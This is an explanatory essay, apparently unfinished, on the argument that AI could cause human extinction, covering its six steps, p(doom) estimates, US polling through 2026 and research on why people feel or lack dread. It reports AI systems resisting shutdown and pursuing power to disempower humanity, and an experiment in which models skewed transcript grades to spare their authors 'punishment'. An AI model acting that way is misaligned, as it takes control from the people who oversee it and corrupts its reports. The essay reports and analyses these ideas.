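# Why arguments about AI extinction move some readers and not others, and how to write about them

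## What is the argument, and what does it mean to be moved by it?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI systems will cause human extinction, or permanently and severely reduce humanity's power over its own future. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The extinction argument is the chain of reasoning behind that statement, from "AI will become far more capable than people" to "this could kill everyone".

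One advocate who has spent a fair amount of time trying to persuade others of the argument describes three common responses. Some listeners freeze and do not know what to do with themselves, some call it an interesting thought experiment and promise to think it over, and others make a joke, for instance that they never cared much for the world anyway. The advocate thinks freezing is the right reaction for anyone who has fully absorbed and believed the argument, and suggests a visualisation exercise for those who believe it but feel nothing. The advocate adds that people who hear the argument and still do not believe it need not feel anything in particular.

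Someone who politely says "I'll think about it" might have spotted a hole in the reasoning, accepted all of it and felt nothing, or stopped listening a while ago. An observer cannot tell which from the remark alone.

### The argument in six steps

Advocates have never settled on one version. When Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, set out to answer their critics, they complained that there was "no standard argument to respond to". Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, works with two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does it will destroy humanity. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses three steps, mainly in order to list the holes in them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, needs six. A plainer and much more confident statement is MIRI's *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence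 Research Institute, which holds that extinction is what will happen by default. Put together, the versions come to roughly this:

1. Companies will build AI systems that pursue goals, because a system that can see a long task through is worth a lot of money. Objection: a system can be very capable without coming to want anything.
2. Developers will not be able to make sure that these goals are the ones they intended. Objection: language models already have a good grasp of what people want and why.
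3. The systems will become much better than people at the things that bring power, such as science, strategy, engineering and persuasion. Objection: machines that strong may be a long way off.
4. Systems with the wrong goals will come into conflict with people over control, since power and resources help with almost any goal and a shutdown helps with almost none. Objection: an agent can find power useful and still not want it at any price.
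5. The systems will win. Objection: superior thinking is only one kind of power, and may not beat all the others.
6. Humanity will die out, or will live on with no further say over its future. Objection: killing every last human being is extremely difficult.

MIRI counts a system as goal-oriented if it keeps adjusting what it does to bring about a particular outcome. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which takes pieces because that helps it win, without hating its opponent or feeling anything at all. So the reply that machines have no desires doesn't answer the first step of the argument as MIRI means it. A better reply is that nobody has shown that capability brings this sort of persistence. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* makes that complaint against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The reviewer later added a note about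 an experiment by the AI company Anthropic that might be evidence against this complaint. Models had to grade transcripts, and learned that a bad grade would bring "punishment" on the transcript's author. They gave good grades about 74% of the time, and 3% of the time when the rule changed so that good grades brought the punishment.

The second step rests on how developers make these systems. Rather than writing the goals in, they run a training process that rewards good performance and preserves whatever inner workings produce it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a simple case in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent learned to seek keys as well as chests, and in settings with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts the extinction argument, accepts that such failures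 happen but thinks they shrink as systems grow more capable and see more of the world. As a test, Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o to imagine itself a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. MIRI replies to this kind of evidence that a system can pass an ethics test without having the values being tested. Both sides would expect the model to refuse, so a chat transcript cannot show which of them is right.

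Of the doubts about the argument, those about AI's capabilities have held up worst over time. Kestin and Soares point out in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad over a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted.

The fourth step relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different aims will find some of the same means useful, including power. Thorstad accepts this but denies that it is enough for the extinction argument, which also requires agents that want power so much, and care so little about the harm, that they would disempower all of humanity to get it. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other things matter too. MIRI thinks mere indifference to human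 life would be enough, just as builders are indifferent to the crabgrass on a construction site. Much of the disagreement about power is therefore a disagreement about goals, and depends on whether training will leave AI systems with a reasonable concern for people.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that works on national security, is the best-known sceptic of the last step. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he argues that wiping out the species would not be easy. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* summarises the finding as that extinction is possible but extremely difficult to cause, with pandemics a likelier route than nuclear war or climate change. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI that had already taken control would be in no hurry. The two are partly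 answering different questions, since Vermeer asks how hard it would be to kill everyone and the Observatory assumes that people have already lost control. Even if Vermeer is right, there could still be an existential risk, because permanent disempowerment counts as one. Carlsmith's six premises end with disempowerment and don't require anyone to die.

### Putting a number on it

A person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe is nicknamed p(doom). Carlsmith calculates one by giving each premise a probability, assuming the earlier premises hold, and multiplying these together. People who all think every step is more likely than not can still reach very different totals. With six steps, someone who gives each a 60% chance ends up just under 5%, while someone who gives each 90% gets 53%, and someone who gives each 98% gets 89%.

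Carlsmith put p(doom) at about 5% in 2021 and above 10% a year later, with a warning that his estimate was highly unstable. MIRI's research leadership puts it above 90%. The two estimates measure slightly different things. Carlsmith's covers only one kind of catastrophe, before 2070, while MIRI's has no such deadline and assumes that governments don't try aggressively to prevent the outcome. Any p(doom) comes with conditions like these, which people often leave out when they quote the number.

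Someone who rejects the six steps still has other arguments to consider. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, includes several that don't depend on an AI turning against people. AI could speed up the development of other dangerous technologies and make them available to more people. It could give some people enough power to impose a future that everyone else would consider a catastrophe. Competition could push developers or states to take risks that none of them wants, and events could start to move too fast for people to steer. Each argument has its own objections. For example, the argument about some people gaining too much power applies to anything that makes people more powerful, not just AI.

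### Four meanings of "compelling"

When somebody calls the extinction argument compelling, or says it left them cold, they may be describing whether they can follow it, whether they think its conclusion is likely, what they feel, or what they do. A reader's affective response is what they feel when they read the argument, which may be dread, anger, boredom or nothing at all.

Understanding the argument, believing it, feeling dread and acting on it do not always go together, as four invented readers show. A philosophy teacher can recite all six steps and the usual reply to each objection, but is convinced that the step about wrong goals is mistaken, and so puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten thousand. An actuary finds the steps sound and puts the chance at 20%, but doesn't lose sleep over it. A nurse with a new baby lies awake worrying, though she thinks the chance is only 2%. A shopkeeper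 could not retell the argument, has no estimate and feels no dread, but signs a petition for tighter control of AI because a trusted friend asked, and then writes to a member of parliament about it.

The actuary and the nurse have real counterparts. One forum post is titled *I don't feel emotionally motivated to work on AI safety even though I'm intellectually convinced that it's important*. In another, *Feelings about the end of the world*, a parent cannot bear the thought that their young son might not grow up, yet says only that they aren't confident humanity has at least a 99% chance of surviving.

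### How researchers measure each one

The simplest way to find out whether people follow an argument is to ask what they know about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts that measured familiarity with the ideas separately from concern about the danger. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. This is a rough test, since an expert may know the idea by another name, but it suggests that some experts have opinions about the argument without knowing one of its main steps.

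To measure how probable people think extinction is, researchers ask for a number or offer ranges. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard, asking for the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The seven possible answers ran from under 5% to above 95%. The philosophy teacher and the nurse would have chosen the same answer, although the nurse's estimate is two hundred times the teacher's. Kestin and Soares also asked how far people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 people whose answers they could match agreed with it to some degree, while 57% put the probability at 40% or more. The audience had chosen to attend, so neither figure describes the public, but we would expect such a gap if "this deserves priority"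 and "this will probably happen" are separate judgments.

Researchers can also ask people to rate the argument itself, but ratings are hard to interpret. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a poll of Americans, one person rated an argument 4 out of 5 for compellingness but cut their p(doom) from 26% to 0%.

People's answers to a question about how likely a harm is can also reflect how bad they think it would be. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) first asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various harms. They came to suspect that the answers mixed likelihood with severity, so in later rounds they asked about each separately. Participants then rated existential risks as much less likely than immediate harms such as misinformation and job losses, but about equally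 serious if they happened.

Feeling needs a separate question from likelihood, and the clearest work on this comes from health psychology. In *When does risk perception predict protection motivation for health threats?* (2018), Ferrer, Klein and colleagues had 94 people rate 32 conditions, from nosebleeds to heart attacks. One item asked how likely they were to get each condition, and another asked "How fearful are you of getting these conditions in the future?" The two sets of answers correlated at only 0.29, so differences in perceived likelihood accounted for about 8% of the differences in fear. Participants also said which conditions they would most want to rule out if they could. Of the three kinds of risk perception in the study (likelihood, fear and a gut sense of vulnerability), fear predicted these choices best. With the other two held constant, people gave lower priority to conditions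 they thought likelier, probably in part because the likeliest conditions on the list, such as a runny nose, are also trivial. Controlling for severity removed most of that effect and reduced the effect of fear by nearly half.

This finding may not apply directly to AI. Fear mattered somewhat less for the more serious conditions, and extinction is more serious than any of them. People were also choosing how they would use an imaginary power, which is different from taking real action. In a side study with 40 people, the same item correlated more strongly with intentions to protect oneself (0.74) than with reported behaviour (0.47).

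Behaviour is the hardest of the four to measure, and researchers often measure something close to it instead. Hoes and Gilardi counted supporting a petition and signing one as separate outcomes. The gap between believing and acting is familiar from research on climate change, which is a much larger field. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports that 85% of people worldwide believe the climate is changing, but that many of them do nothing about it.

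The best evidence that these outcomes respond to different things comes from *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, which tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer raised belief the most, by 2.3%. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6%. Stirring up negative emotion raised willingness to share information by 12.1%, and it would have looked like the most effective intervention if the researchers had measured only sharing. None of the 11 increased the effort people put into a tree-planting task, and several reduced it.

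It is easy to make the same mistake with claims about framing. Framing is the choice of theme, emphasis and wording a writer uses to present the same underlying claim. For example, a writer can present the dangers of AI through jobs and children or through extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) compares such themes by their potential to mobilise people, and a theme could rate poorly on that measure with readers who had followed every step of the argument and thought the conclusion quite likely.

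## Who worries about AI extinction, and who does not?

Most Americans in a September 2026 poll saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed 2,064 US adults for the news outlet Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none.

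"Terrified" overstates the poll result. Public First asked about the size of a risk, and the share drops from a majority to 37% without the people who chose "moderate". The 17% are also hard to interpret. If they meant their answer literally, about one American in six agrees with MIRI's research leadership, whose p(doom) is above 90%. Some may hold that view, but others may have picked a strong answer to show that they dislike AI or find the prospect frightening.

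In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll instead asked adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. It found that 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. A person can be concerned about something that "could potentially" happen while thinking it very unlikely, so the 73% who were very or somewhat concerned did not necessarily expect extinction.

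Much of this worry also has little to do with the extinction argument, whose six steps are about AI systems that pursue goals of their own. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Still, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

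YouGov, another polling company, has asked about extinction more than once. In April 2023 it asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were, if at all, that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). In November 2023 it used the same words with a smaller sample of 1,989, and the figure was 43% (YouGov, 2023). At the end of 2024 the figure was 36% in a survey of 1,110 adults, which MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes in almost identical terms.

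Concern then rose again, mainly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, reports that concern among liberals had risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while among conservatives it had gone from 45% to 44%.

### A month of warnings

Public First collected its answers in September 2026, an unusual month in the debate over AI's dangers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". According to Landymore, Coxon claimed that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published a long essay calling on the top American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes a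 forum in Washington that week headlined by the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Trump called the alarm a hoax.

The news may not explain the whole result. *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026), a conservative column in Townhall, compares the Politico poll with one from December 2025, in which Americans split about equally between supporting data centres, opposing them and having no clear view. It concludes that opinion has changed enormously in under a year. But the two polls cover different subjects, and someone can be relaxed about a data centre and still think AI might kill everyone, or the other way round.

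A 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll is a closer comparison. GDN Online reports that 61% of respondents agreed that AI poses risks to humanity, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. The 61% is close to Politico's 63%, although "poses risks to humanity" is a weaker claim. The 2023 poll also came out amid heavy publicity, as a Senate panel discussed how to regulate AI. YouGov's figures for the following year and a half suggest that the worry then faded, and the worry of September 2026 could fade too.

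General unease about AI, by contrast, was already high before September. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. In June, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the same as in 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). In October polls, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026), and 57% said it is bad for society, compared with 42% who said it is good (Political Wire, *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society*, 2026).

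Measuring how September's news affected fears of extinction would require polls that asked the same question shortly before and shortly after it. The closest available comparison is a YouGov survey from the spring of 2026, in which 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. That is lower than the September figures for both liberals and conservatives, even though the spring question was broader. Concern may have risen over the summer, but the difference in wording makes this weak evidence.

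Many people seem to have found the warnings credible. About half of those in the Politico poll thought AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity mean it, while 26% thought it was marketing to make the products look more powerful. Yet Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Perhaps people find it easier to believe executives they distrust when those executives are criticising their own product.

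### Why another study found mostly optimists

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They wanted to learn whether people believe that AI is very bad, will take over the world or will replace people. They surveyed 402 US adults about AI's effect on themselves and on society, and tested whether a brief session with a popular chatbot made a difference. Most participants disagreed with doom statements and took a more optimistic view.

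The wording of the questions probably accounts for a lot of the difference, because the same person can seem optimistic in one survey and worried in another. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of AI destroying humanity would say no if a researcher asked whether AI will take over the world, because they think it probably won't. The same person would very likely tell Public First that the risk is at least moderate, since 10% is a lot when everyone's life is at stake, and might tell Quinnipiac that they are "very concerned".

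Questions about concern also don't make clear whether people should take the probability of extinction into account or just say how they feel about the outcome. Nearly everyone would be unhappy about the end of the human race, so respondents who only consider the outcome will sound worried even if they think it is very unlikely. Asking about likelihood avoids this problem but has its own difficulties. In 2023, 44% of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but even more said the same about nuclear weapons, world war and an act of God.

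The date of Guingrich and Graziano's study also matters because, as the psychology news site PsyPost noted in its report on it, views could change as people gained new experience of AI. The paper was out by mid-2025, more than a year before Coxon resigned.

The third difference is who answered. Psychologists often recruit from online panels whose members are unlike the country as a whole. Sample size is not the problem, because 402 randomly chosen people would give a margin of error of about five percentage points, far too small to turn a worried majority into an unworried one. *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity* (Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) used a sample of 159 Americans recruited from an online panel, of whom 56% leaned left and 45% were not at all religious. Because politics and religion are both related to opinions about AI, a panel like that can misrepresent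 the public while still being useful for comparing the people in it.

### The parties have swapped places

Politics has only recently become one of the clearest dividing lines, and the two sides have switched places. In the 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 70% of Trump voters agreed that AI could threaten humankind, compared with 60% of Biden voters. In the 2026 Politico poll, 70% of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters. Other polls show the same reversal, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) has the widest gap.

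| When | Poll | Answer | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos, in GDN Online | AI could threaten humankind | 60% (Biden voters) | 70% (Trump voters) |
| 2023 | YouGov | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% (liberals) | 45% (conservatives) |
| 2023 | Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 46% (Democrats) | 59% (Republicans) |
| June 2026 | Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 56% (Democrats) | 49% (Republicans) |
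| September 2026 | Politico, in The Express Tribune | At least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) |
| September 2026 | YouGov | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) |
| September 2026 | YouGov | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% (Democrats) | 29% (Republicans) |

Pew found that the swap on AI in general had happened by June, so September's news cannot explain it. The share of liberal Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 45% in 2023 to 63%, much like the rise YouGov found in liberals' worry about extinction. Pew also found that concern among conservative Republicans had dropped by 14 points since 2023, whereas YouGov found no real change in conservatives' worry about extinction. Some conservatives may have warmed to AI in everyday life without coming to think extinction is less likely.

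The most extreme belief about extinction is barely partisan. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the Politico results by how people voted in 2024. Among both Harris and Trump voters, 17% thought destruction almost certain, and 29% of Harris voters and 27% of Trump voters thought the risk moderate. Almost all the difference was in the answer in between, "significant", which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose. The two groups differed more on what to do, with 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters favouring a pause in development.

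None of these polls tested why the parties swapped. One plausible reason is that people take cues from politicians they already support, and Trump has been promoting AI while dismissing the existential risk. Liberals might also have turned against AI because they associate it with people they oppose. A reader's politics now predicts their reaction better than it did at the time of most academic studies. Coelho and colleagues, in a paper accepted in June 2025, found no significant correlation between political orientation and fear of AI surpassing human intelligence. Pew's 2025 survey found the two parties one point apart.

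All of this concerns the United States. In Britain, the research organisation NatCen (2025) also found that people's views on the benefits and disadvantages of different uses of AI vary with their politics, but its report covers particular applications and their regulation.

### Personality, gender and a sense of control

Personality researchers have rarely asked about extinction. Most of their scales measure attitudes to AI in general, and nearly all their findings are correlations, which can't show that a trait causes the worry. Guingrich and Graziano found that people took a more favourable view of AI's large-scale impact if they were more agreeable, less lonely, less neurotic (less prone to anxiety and other negative emotions) and in better social health. Loneliness might make people gloomy about AI, but it is equally possible that people having a bad year answer every question more negatively.

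Plenty of people like AI and also fear where it is going, so a person's general attitude to AI is a weak guide to their fear of the worst outcome. Coelho and colleagues measured attitudes to AI and fear of the technological singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and starts improving itself. One of the seven items on their fear scale was about AI becoming "uncontrollable". On average, participants leaned towards a positive attitude to AI and also towards fear of the singularity. The correlation between the two was −0.30, so differences in one account for only about 9% of the differences in the other.

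The same study gives some of the few available effect sizes. Women reported more fear of the singularity than men, with a rank-biserial correlation of 0.27. If we picked one woman and one man from the sample at random, the woman would be more fearful about 63% of the time, so a writer who guessed a reader's reaction from gender alone would be wrong more than a third of the time. More religious participants expected worse consequences from the singularity (a correlation of 0.21), and so did people who couldn't program (0.16), though the listed consequences were things like increased loneliness. Neither group was significantly more afraid.

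Clearer Thinking, an organisation that runs psychological studies and makes tools for better reasoning, found similarly small effects. It asked 403 participants about 16 possible problems with AI, from the environmental cost of data centres to the suffering of AI systems themselves. Demographics explained only 8% of the variation in how concerned participants were. Only being a woman and being spiritual made more than a negligible difference, and both effects were very modest.

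In Britain, concern about AI also seems to influence women's behaviour more than men's. In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, Stephany and Duszynski (2026) analysed government surveys of about 9,172 people from 2023 and 2024. They found that 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week, and that the gap was especially wide among people who worried about its effects on society. Perceived risk predicted women's use of AI better than men's. Stephany and Duszynski argue that women's caution may be a reasonable response to unresolved harms, and that men's lower concern shouldn't be the standard for judging women's. Those harms include damage to mental health and the environment, so it is unclear whether fear of extinction has the same effect.

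*On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025) tries to measure "AI pessimism aversion", an overly optimistic view of AI's benefits that neglects its dangers. Among 543 people from several countries, those with an internal locus of control, who believe they control their own lives, had more positive attitudes to AI, and pessimism aversion accounted for part of that link. A dislike of risk made little difference, which surprised the researchers.

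The new measure overlapped strongly with simple questions about whether people felt positive or negative about AI, so it may be measuring much the same thing. The name also implies that the optimists are ignoring something, but a person who has looked at the dangers and decided they are small could easily get a high score for optimism.

### Does knowing more about AI make people more worried?

Whether people worry about AI depends on what they know and which of its effects they have in mind. In Guingrich and Graziano's study, people who were more at ease with technology had more favourable views of AI's impact. But in a 2023 YouGov survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Similarly, in a late-2024 survey reported by MarketingProfs, 49% of people who said they knew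 a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall. Having worked in technology made little difference in YouGov's spring 2026 survey, where 43% of people who had done so were concerned about a technology ending the human race, compared with 41% of all adults.

These results can all be true. People who are at ease with technology tend to like it, and Coelho and colleagues' participants showed that people can like AI and still fear its future. Using AI often may also make it easier to believe the third step of the extinction argument, about systems becoming much better than people. Age could matter too. The Los Angeles Times reports that adults under 30 are more concerned about AI than those aged 60 or over. If younger people also use AI more, some of the apparent effect of using it will be due to age.

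*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that the least concerned of its 111 expert participants were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts such as instrumental convergence, and suggests that communication should begin with clear explanations of these ideas. That would help if sceptics are unworried because they don't know the arguments. But the cause could run the other way, since researchers who find the danger implausible have less reason to read about it than those who are already worried. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

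### Beliefs about the end of the world

Many people have ideas about how the world will end long before they hear an argument about AI. Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common*, studied what these ideas are and how they relate to people's reactions to global risks. Earlier research had mostly asked only whether people thought the end was near. After six pilot studies with 2,079 participants in all, the team had a questionnaire, the End of World Beliefs Scale, that measures five facets:

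- perceived closeness, or how soon the end will come
- anthropogenic causality, or whether humans will cause it
- theogenic causality, or whether God or another supernatural force will cause it
- personal control, or how much influence people think they have over it themselves
- emotional valence, or whether the end will ultimately be good or bad

The main study surveyed 1,409 Americans who were Catholic, mainline Protestant, evangelical Protestant, Jewish, Muslim or had no religion. The researchers preregistered it, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. According to *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026), each participant filled in the scale and then read about one randomly assigned kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. The technological risks included unregulated AI.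 Participants then said how severe the risk was, how much of its damage they could tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it, such as martial law or spending a massive part of the national budget.

About a third of participants thought the world would end in their lifetime. They rated the risks as more severe than others did and were more willing to support extreme action. People who thought humans would cause the end also took the risks more seriously, while those who expected a divine cause were less willing to support extreme action.

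The natural explanation is that the two beliefs differ on whether anyone can prevent the end. People could presumably stop if they were the cause, but a law or a budget would not change what God has decided, and a believer who expects something better afterwards may have no reason to want it to. Evangelical Protestants and Muslims were the most likely to expect a divine cause, and also tended to see the end more positively.

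Religious readers are not all unworried about AI. Billet says in UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* that religious and non-religious participants alike believed humans play an important role in humanity's fate, and a person can believe in both human and divine causes. In the 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, evangelical Christians were more likely to agree strongly that AI presents risks to humanity. An evangelical reader might therefore find the danger entirely believable, perhaps because the end already seems close, and still see little point in a treaty to prevent it.

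The other two facets are less straightforward. People who thought the end would be a good thing tolerated more risk, as expected, but they also gave more support to extreme action against it, which puzzled the researchers. People who felt more personal control were more accepting of dramatic government interventions. By contrast, Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Los Angeles Times that there was nothing he could do to control AI. He brought up the film *The Terminator*, in which robots come back and kill everybody, but his main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

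Billet and colleagues found that the facets still predicted people's responses after controlling for other characteristics, including neuroticism, political conservatism, religious fundamentalism and a general tendency to believe in conspiracies. That makes the findings more convincing, but the design is still correlational. The researchers randomised which risk people read about, not what they believed about the end of the world, so something unmeasured in people's upbringing could have shaped both their beliefs and their responses.

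We can also learn less from the study about AI than about global risks taken together. If participants were split evenly among the five kinds of risk, about 280 read about technological ones. If the religious groups were also equal in size, fewer than 50 of those readers came from each group. That is too few to say with confidence how evangelicals, for example, differ from non-religious people in their response to AI.

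## Why can someone accept the argument and feel nothing?

The actuary who thinks the extinction argument is sound, puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and still sleeps well is harder to explain than someone who is calm because they found a hole in the argument. People who work on AI safety have discussed this kind of calm for years, and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* cites a 2007 piece by Yudkowsky.

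Psychologists and campaigners have offered several explanations, and some fit the actuary much better than others. Most of the evidence comes from students and members of the public, and researchers rarely asked them whether they accepted the extinction argument. An explanation can therefore be true of people in general but not of the actuary, for instance if it explains why people don't believe the argument.

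### Feelings and probabilities

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) argues that people judge how likely and how bad a risk is while also having an immediate feeling about it, such as fear or dread. The judgment and the feeling usually agree, but they depend on partly different things. When they conflict, the feeling often has more influence on what people do. What people feel now can also differ from what they expect to feel later, so an actuary may know that a catastrophe would be devastating and still feel nothing about it today.

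Feelings barely respond to probability. In several experiments, researchers told volunteers that they might get a painful electric shock at the end of a countdown, and measured their heart rate and skin conductance while they waited. The threat of a stronger shock produced more arousal, but the chance of getting one made no difference unless it was zero. Rottenstreich and Hsee found something similar when they asked people how much they would pay to avoid a bad outcome. People would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid a brief but painful shock, they would pay $7 when the chance was 1% and $10 when it was 99%.

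This could explain how the nurse with a new baby can be frightened at 2% while the actuary is calm at 20%. If feelings respond to the thought of the outcome and hardly at all to the odds, they depend mainly on whether a person has pictured that outcome. An argument that raises someone's p(doom) from 5% to 20% may then not change how they feel.

How easily people can picture an outcome seems to matter. In one study that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people were willing to pay more for flight insurance against death from terrorist acts than for insurance against death from all causes, even though the second policy includes the first. The extinction argument is more like the second policy, because its fifth step, that the systems will win, gives the reader nothing to picture. There is some evidence that vividness matters for AI risk too. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make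 it vivid* reports a test of stories about AI risk and concludes that vivid ones may work well, particularly if they show how the danger affects people.

Evolution may play a part too. Monkeys raised in cages don't fear snakes at first, but they quickly learn to after watching another monkey react to one with fear. When researchers showed them a film in which a monkey seemed just as frightened of a flower, they didn't learn to fear flowers. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that people can likewise know that cars and smoking are dangerous without feeling much fear of them. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, makes the same point about superintelligent AI, which doesn't resemble anything people fear by instinct. However, many people fear nuclear weapons, which don't resemble those things either.

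The psychologist Paul Slovic and others proposed a related idea, the affect heuristic. *Affect Risk and Decision Making* describes it as a mental shortcut in which people consult their overall good or bad impression of something because that is easier than weighing up reasons. Dangerous activities often have large benefits, since people would otherwise avoid them, yet people tend to assume that the more beneficial something is, the less risky it is. Someone who loves using a chatbot might therefore underestimate the dangers of AI. That would help explain a low p(doom), but the actuary's p(doom) is already high.

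Slovic's research also makes a lack of fear harder to explain. He and Peters found that people's perceptions of risk depend mainly on dread, which goes with a lack of control and the potential for catastrophe, and on how new, unobservable or delayed the danger seems. AI extinction seems to score very high on both, so we might expect people to find it unusually frightening. Loewenstein and colleagues could reply that people who feel nothing haven't formed a clear image of it, but that explanation is circular if the only evidence for it is the lack of fear. A proper test would measure what people picture separately from what they feel.

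### Numbing to large numbers

PauseAI also blames scope insensitivity, the tendency for concern to grow much more slowly than the number of people in danger. Suppose, as an illustration, that concern grows with the square root of the number of deaths. The death of all eight billion people alive would then feel only about 89 times worse than the loss of a city of a million, although it would kill 8,000 times as many people.

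The same curve also distorts comparisons that involve probability. PauseAI argues that a 1% chance of eight billion deaths should matter as much as the certain death of 80 million people, because the expected number of deaths is the same. On the square-root curve, 80 million certain deaths produce about 8,900 units of concern, while a 1% chance of extinction produces about 890, even for someone who weighs the probability correctly.

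Numbing can't explain why the actuary feels nothing, though, unless the deaths didn't feel real in the first place. The curve flattens but never turns down, so extinction should still feel worse than any other disaster, even if it doesn't feel eight billion times as bad as one death.

### How bad people think extinction is

Perhaps people feel little because they don't think extinction is much worse than other catastrophes. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this on about 2,500 members of the public and students in Britain and the United States. They adapted a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, asking people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%.

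Most people ranked these in the expected order, with no catastrophe best and extinction worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. Someone who counts only the people who die should choose the first difference, which is four times as large, or more than eight times as large on the square-root curve. Someone who thinks mainly about humanity's future should choose the second, since humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people but not from losing everyone. Parfit thought the second difference was greater and expected most people to disagree.

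They did. In the basic version of the question, only 23% of the British participants who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad in this way. Other participants saw altered versions, and their answers changed a great deal:

| What participants read | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
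| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | | |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | | |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and much better future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

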